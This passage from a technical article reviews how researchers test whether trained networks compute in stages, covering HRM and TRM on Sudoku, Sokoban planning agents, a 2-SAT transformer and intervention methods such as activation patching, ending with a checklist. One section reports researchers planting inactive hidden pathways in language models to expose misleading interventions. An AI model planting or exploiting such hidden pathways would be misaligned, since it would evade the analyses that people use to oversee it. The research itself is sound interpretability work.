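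Replacing the high-level state in round 16 leaves only about 12% of cells correct. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in one cell out of nine by chance, so the output has essentially become the other puzzle's board. Replacing the state in round 5 is more informative about search, because HRM has 11 rounds left and receives the real clues in each, yet seldom gets back to the right board. A search that compared its board with the clues would immediately reject the other puzzle's digits. Ren and Liu's conflict count E would not detect them, because a correct solution to another puzzle has no repeated digits.

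Rodrigues and Kang nevertheless describe HRM as refining a solution step by step. As part of their evidence, they moved high-level states between rounds of the same puzzle. Moving a state from a late round into round 3 raised accuracy by up to 0.8 points, while moving an earlier state into a later round lowered it by up to 0.6. These are averages over 1,000 puzzles, which can hide sudden jumps, so the result is compatible with the plateaus Ren and Liu saw in single runs.

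Mazes leave much less to explain than Sudoku because most of the improvement happens by round 2. The share of boards with a valid route was 24.7% after round 1, 88.7% after round 2, and about 93% later. If HRM explores several paths, it has mostly finished by the second round. The states also play different roles in mazes. From round 5 on, replacing the low-level state cut the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last round.

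A backtracking solver has to detect contradictions, so it matters whether HRM represents them. After the last round, linear probes on the high-level state predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit was repeated in its row, column or box, and with 82.5% accuracy whether the digit was correct. The second result is only slightly better than always predicting "correct", because around 80% of cells are correct.

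Rodrigues and Kang then removed the directions that the probes used, which did about as little damage as removing random directions. The states contain information about conflicts, but these tests provide no evidence that HRM relies on those particular directions to use it.

They also trained sparse autoencoders, which learn to represent a state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. The share of valid maze routes fell by 2.99 and 3.35 points, respectively. When 16 features were removed, removing the most active ones lowered Sudoku accuracy more than removing random ones (3.08 points against 2.13), but this advantage disappeared with 32 and 64. Training HRM with corrections for all the updates within a round didn't produce an advantage either.

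Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the state, but there may be a simpler reason for the similar losses. Of the 2,048 features in the Sudoku dictionary, 704 were never active and another 1,095 were active less than 0.1% of the time. If the random features came from the whole dictionary, a set of 50 would contain only about six that were active more often than that. It would be odd if removing such a set did as much harm as removing the 50 most active features.

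But both tests also replace HRM's state with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, and the copying errors could cause most of the loss. Passing the state through the autoencoder without removing any features would show how much of the loss they cause.

### What a changed cell means

Suppose two blanks in a row must contain a 4 and a 7, and the network is almost undecided about the order:

| | First cell is 4 | Second cell is 4 | Decoded digits |
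|---|---|---|---|
| Round 6 | 51% | 49% | 4, 7 |
| Round 7 | 49% | 49% | 7, 7 |
| Round 8 | 49% | 51% | 7, 4 |

The remaining probability is on 7 in each case. No probability has moved by more than two points, although the boards seem to show a guess, a contradiction and a correction. The repeated 7 appears only because the decoder chooses each cell's digit separately. Wang and colleagues marked changed cells in grey and rule violations in red, and this example would produce both.

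The board also leaves out the alternatives to the digits it displays. For another trained TRM, Krishna and colleagues kept the four most probable digits in each blank and had a classical backtracking program look for a legal combination. This raised the share of puzzles solved by 22 percentage points. The gain shows that the right digit was often among the top four when the board displayed a different one. It doesn't show that TRM searches, because the program did the searching.

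A changed digit therefore shows only that a different digit is now the most probable one in that cell. If the earlier digit had a probability near 1, the change also shows that the network sometimes writes down digits it hasn't proved. The network could be revising its answer in any of several ways, including leaving a saddle point. Most changes seem to be minor inside the network. Krishna and colleagues found that many rounds before the solution also changed the board, but changed the high-level state much less than the round that solved the puzzle.

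An unchanged board doesn't exclude backtracking either, because HRM could try and reject digits within the 24 layers between two boards.

A test for backtracking on the boards would restrict the comparison to digits with a high probability and check three things. A contradiction should come before the change. The digits that followed from the rejected guess should disappear with it, while earlier ones stay. The rejected digit should not return while the earlier digits are the same, because a backtracking solver has already ruled it out. A run that drifts around a saddle point may return to the same wrong board many times. Counting how often a run returns to a rejected board could therefore distinguish the two, which Lai and colleagues' count of board changes can't do.

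## What intermediate predictions cannot show, and how interventions help

A Sudoku network could try out and reject digits in a part of its state that the output head never reads, and no record of its boards would reveal this. The same gap exists in any network whose state holds more than its prediction. Split the state after round t into $r_t$, the part the head reads, and $s_t$, the part it ignores. With F and G for the two halves of the trained update,

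$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t, s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = G(r_t, s_t), \qquad \hat{y}^{(t)} = R(r_t).$$

The trajectory contains only the values $R(r_t)$, so it doesn't determine G or how much F depends on $r_t$. A network can therefore compute the answer entirely in s and copy it into r in the last round, or write approximations into r that no later round uses. The state usually has plenty of room for this, because a linear head with one output reads only one direction. In a state of 128 numbers, 127 independent directions can change without affecting the prediction.

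### Same predictions, different procedures

Formula A from the counting section has three clauses, a naive sum $S_1$ of 0.75, overlap terms $S_2$ = 0.3125 and $S_3$ = 0.0625, and a count of 0.5. Two hypothetical networks each run for three rounds.

- Network P keeps its estimate in r. It starts with $S_1$, subtracts $S_2$ in round 2 and adds $S_3$ in round 3.
- Network Q finds the exact count in round 1 by listing all the assignments, and stores it in s. It writes $S_1$ and then $S_1 - S_2$ into r without ever using them, and copies the stored count into r in round 3.

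Both networks output 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.5. They also agree on every other formula with three clauses, because inclusion–exclusion is exact after three terms. We therefore can't tell the networks apart by recording more of these formulas.

The same procedure can also produce different trajectories. A third network could run P's arithmetic in s and leave r at zero until round 3. Its predictions would be 0, 0 and 0.5, so it would appear to solve the problem suddenly in round 3. NeuroSAT's flat vote seems to be a milder case of this.

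Probes on s help only partly. A probe could find the exact count in Q's state after round 1, but it wouldn't show whether round 3 uses that count. Finding that out requires changing something during the run.

### Cutting, swapping and overwriting

The weakest intervention drops one message in one round. Take the road A–B–C–D again, with stretches of length 1 and a direct road of length 5 from A to D. In Bellman–Ford, dropping the message from B to C has these effects:

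| Round without the message | D's distance after round 3 |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |

B has no route to pass on in round 1, and C already has what D needs by round 3. If a trained network's answer for D also changes only when the message is cut in round 2, the network needs that message in the same round as Bellman–Ford. The cut doesn't show what the message contains. In a network that adds up its messages, replacing a message with an average one disrupts the network less than deleting it, because deletion also shrinks the total.

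A stronger test replaces part of the state with the same part from a run on another problem. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Suppose the other problem is

(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or (x5 and x6 and x7),

with a naive sum of 0.625 and a count of 0.508. Copy its r after round 1 into the run on formula A. Network P then applies A's corrections and ends at 0.625 − 0.3125 + 0.0625 = 0.375, while Q still ends at 0.5. Since 0.375 is the answer to neither problem, P is unlikely to produce it by accident. Swapping a whole state, as in the experiments on HRM, is less specific because it moves everything in the state at once.

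The strongest test sets the decoded quantity to a chosen value and follows every later round. Suppose one raises the estimate for formula A from 0.75 to 0.85 after round 1:

| Procedure | Rounds 2 and 3, undisturbed | Rounds 2 and 3, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| adds inclusion–exclusion terms (P) | 0.4375, 0.5 | 0.5375, 0.6 |
| multiplies the naive sum by one factor, as KLM does | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.567, 0.567 |
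| rings around a fixed point | 0.4375, 0.516 | 0.4125, 0.522 |
| never uses the displayed value (Q) | 0.4375, 0.5 | 0.4375, 0.5 |

Only the first two procedures correct a naive sum, and the size of the change distinguishes those two. No one has yet run this experiment on the formula-counting network. A cruder version is to erase the quantity, which can show that later rounds depend on it but not how they use it.

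### A perfect score need not identify the algorithm

Causal abstraction turns swaps into a general test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers assign each variable of the algorithm to a part of the network's state, make the same swap in the algorithm and the network, and compare the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the outputs agree.

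Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such a score rules out other explanations. They trained a network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to test every group of neurons. They tried just two candidate algorithms, and both scored 1, each in several places in the network. They also found many parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and a single part often had several consistent interpretations as logic gates.

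Such coincidences happen easily in tiny networks with true/false variables. A numerical variable such as the naive sum gives more specific predictions, like the 0.375 above. Some of the ambiguity is also harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes an interpretation from the different circuits that can implement it, so finding one algorithm in two circuits is less troubling than finding two algorithms in the same circuit.

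The map from states to variables needs limits too. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) discusses a network that stores 1/x for a positive input x, and an incorrect description in which it stores x. Swaps can't reveal the error, because any state with the right x also has the right 1/x. If the map must be linear, a direct comparison of states does reveal it. With no limit on the map, the test can't rule out any description. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm.

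### Controls, and edits that mislead

Almost any large change to a state will alter the answer. Repeating an edit with changes of the same size in random directions shows how much of the effect is general damage. But this control can be too weak. In the shortest-path network of Mirjanić and colleagues, the states varied mostly along three directions, so a random direction points mostly where they hardly vary. A fairer comparison uses directions along which the states vary about as much as they do along the edited one.

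A good control for a swap uses the state from a different problem in which the quantity has the same value, so the answer should stay the same. If the answer changes, the swap also transferred other information that affects it. Researchers should also repeat the experiment on several networks trained from different random initial weights, since a single network may have learned an unusual procedure.

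An edit can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen build on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which they credit with showing that common interventions push states outside their normal range. The push is harmless if its directions don't affect later layers. Otherwise, it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs.

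Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed whether an intervention depended on them. In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she", and the researchers searched for the direction whose swap best produced the desired answer. When the planted pathways caused unusual activity in single neurons, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from those pathways.

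Measuring how far an edited state lies from the nearest normal states was worse than guessing at detecting these false successes on this task, because they tended to lie closer to normal states than the real successes did. A better test was to limit each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same answer and measure how much of the effect remained. This test was still unreliable when the pathway kept each individual neuron within its range.

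Planted pathways show that the problem can occur, but they don't show how common it is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test that required the search to avoid the main directions of variation. The same check would suit a message-passing network, with the limits applied in the rounds after the edit.

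An edit with no effect can also mislead. If two nodes hold the same information, erasing one may change nothing because the other still supplies it. Palumbo and colleagues point out that one then has to edit both at once. Analysts' choices can also affect the results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and found that evidence about circuits did not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis.

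### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network in these studies, DRC, has a state for every square, which it updates using the states of neighbouring squares. It runs three rounds of these updates (called ticks in the papers) before each move and keeps its state for the next move. Its training rewards only successful play.

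Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does. Another probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Together, these predictions form a decoded plan. When the researchers held the agent still for five moves, giving it 15 extra rounds, the plan matched the agent's later actions more closely. In their examples, plans extend forward from boxes and backward from targets, and open routes replace blocked ones.

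All of this is still only a trajectory. To test whether the agent uses the plan, they built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long way round, and 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the right direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level the long way. These are the success rates, averaged over five probes:

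| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe's. For the agent's route, their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points, so some of them worked quite often. The probe's vectors still had a much higher average success rate, and merely damaging the network's computation would seldom lead to a solved level. The edits write in the first step of the long route, so the success rates mostly show that the edits can control the choice between two routes. The plans decoded afterwards are more informative because, in the published examples, the network had filled in the rest of the long route itself.

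Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on their own copy of the design, using difficult standard levels. For a probe direction p, they made the smallest change to the state h that raises the probe's reading to a chosen level α:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)\,\frac{p}{\|p\|^2}$$

They also set the readings for the other directions to zero. The edit often failed when α was too low, and the agent moved at random when α was too high.

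| Probe | Prediction score (F1, out of 100) | Edit had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| direction of agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the agent's direction predicts fairly well, but edits made with it have little effect on what the agent does. The network often did not make box moves that would obviously have ruined the puzzle. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided such a move, the success rate for boxes rose to 82.5%. They edited only the current square, which may have left the network's state inconsistent. After the edits stopped, the network usually found a better plan again.

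The two groups disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to a search from both ends at once. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. A probe detected no value attached to each plan, and the benefit of extra rounds didn't track the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. They therefore conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. Successful edits to a plan can't settle the disagreement, because they show that the network follows the plan but don't show how it chose that plan.

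*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), examines the update itself. Each square's state has 96 numbers, one per channel. In 59 channels, a high value roughly means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from that square. When the researchers kept these channels from storing information across several moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Directly editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the old agent probe on its best-case measure. The old probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

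The weights suggest how the network backtracks. Some of them extend a path by one square per step. At a wall, a channel's value becomes negative, and the same weights carry the negative value back along the path, so the path fades and an alternative can grow. To test this, the researchers looked for moments in 512 levels when a square's plan value fell by more than half after a neighbouring value had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones.

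The Sudoku studies lack this kind of evidence, which comes from changing one step of the proposed procedure and checking the next. But making a negative value positive both removes the signal to retreat and adds a signal to continue. Setting the value to zero would test the effect of removing the retreat signal alone.

The account also implies that stronger weights should help on large levels, because plan values fade along very long paths. The original network solved zigzag levels only up to 15×15, and multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 extended this to 25×25. Four more networks, trained starting from different random weights, developed similar channels and path-extending weights.

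The researchers could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't know what makes the network switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

### A 2-SAT transformer judged by axioms

Palumbo and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring a proposed algorithm to match the network at every stage. Their test case is a two-layer transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether a formula with ten clauses, two literals per clause and at most five variables is satisfiable. The transformer doesn't repeat its layers, so the stages are parts of the network instead of rounds.

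By their account, the first layer collects the two literals of each clause. The second layer tests the formula against the 32 possible assignments, using 34 neurons that each respond to one or a few of those assignments. The model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

Checking this requires a function $\alpha_i$ that translates the network's state after stage i into the algorithm's terms, and a function $\gamma_i$ that translates back. Let $N_{1..i}$ be the first i stages of the network and $H_{1..i}$ those of the algorithm. For nearly all inputs x, the states should match, and replacing the network's early stages with the algorithm's should not change the output:

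$$\alpha_i\big(N_{1..i}(x)\big) = H_{1..i}(x), \qquad N_{i+1..n}\big(\gamma_i(H_{1..i}(x))\big) = N(x)$$

Two further axioms ask the same of each stage separately, starting from the network's own previous state.

The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. In the simple version, neuron 36 is active if the formula is true when the first two variables are true and the rest false. In the detailed version, it also has to be false when only the second and fourth are true. The failure rates below are upper limits at 95% confidence:

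| Stage | States don't match | Output changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| collecting the clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| testing assignments, simple version | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| testing assignments, detailed version | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simple version preserves the output better but describes the neurons less accurately. Researchers who checked only outputs would have preferred it. The output depends on whether any neuron is active enough, so mistakes about which neurons are active enough have little effect on it.

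The mismatches are probably more common on satisfiable formulas. For an unsatisfiable formula, both versions predict that all 34 neurons are inactive, which is easy to get right. Half the formulas are satisfiable, so if nearly all the mismatches occur on those, the detailed version fails on about 36% of them. The axiom as written counts even one wrong neuron as a failure.

The replacement also relies on amplification. A neuron counts as active above 0.5, but the replacement uses $\gamma$ to set its value to 2. Without this amplification, replacement changes 24.9% of answers with the detailed version and 13.5% with the simple one. The real network seems to add up moderate activity in several neurons, which a plain "or" leaves out. The amplified states may also be unlike any that the network normally produces, a risk that Liu and Chen describe.

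The attention pattern in the second layer did not reveal the algorithm either. The researchers also analysed only one trained network. Trying every assignment is feasible for five variables but not for the 40 in NeuroSAT's training formulas, so the result offers little guidance on what NeuroSAT does.

The method carries over to networks that run in rounds. To show why the algorithm has to run from the start, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the clauses in its first stage with random ones. The results of the separate checks of later stages didn't change. In the checks from the start, the share of changed outputs after the second stage rose from 1.3% to 3.1%. If each stage fails on at most a share ε of inputs, the guarantee is only that the states after i stages fail to match on at most a share iε of inputs. For a network with 26 rounds and a 2% failure rate per round, that would allow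 mismatches on up to 52% of inputs.

### Checklist for a claim that a network computes something in stages

1. Is each stage specific enough to calculate its value for a new input? "The naive sum, 0.75" is specific enough, and "a rough first guess" isn't.
2. Could the necessary information have reached the output head by the round in question?
3. Did training apply the loss to the early predictions, or only to the last one?
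4. Did the researchers compare the predictions with rival quantities, on inputs where the rivals differ? Did they show single runs, including failed ones?
5. Did anyone change the quantity during a run? If so, did later rounds change by the amount the algorithm predicts, or did the answers just get worse?
6. Did equally large changes in other directions, or swaps between problems with the same value, have less effect?
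7. Did the states stay within their normal range after the edit, in later rounds as well?
8. How flexible was the map from states to variables? Would it also have fitted an untrained network or a wrong algorithm?
9. Did the researchers run the whole algorithm from the input and compare it with the states at every stage, as well as with the final answer?
10. Does the result hold for several trained networks, and for problems larger than those that suggested it?
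11. On what share of inputs does the account fail, and does it fail more often on the hard ones?
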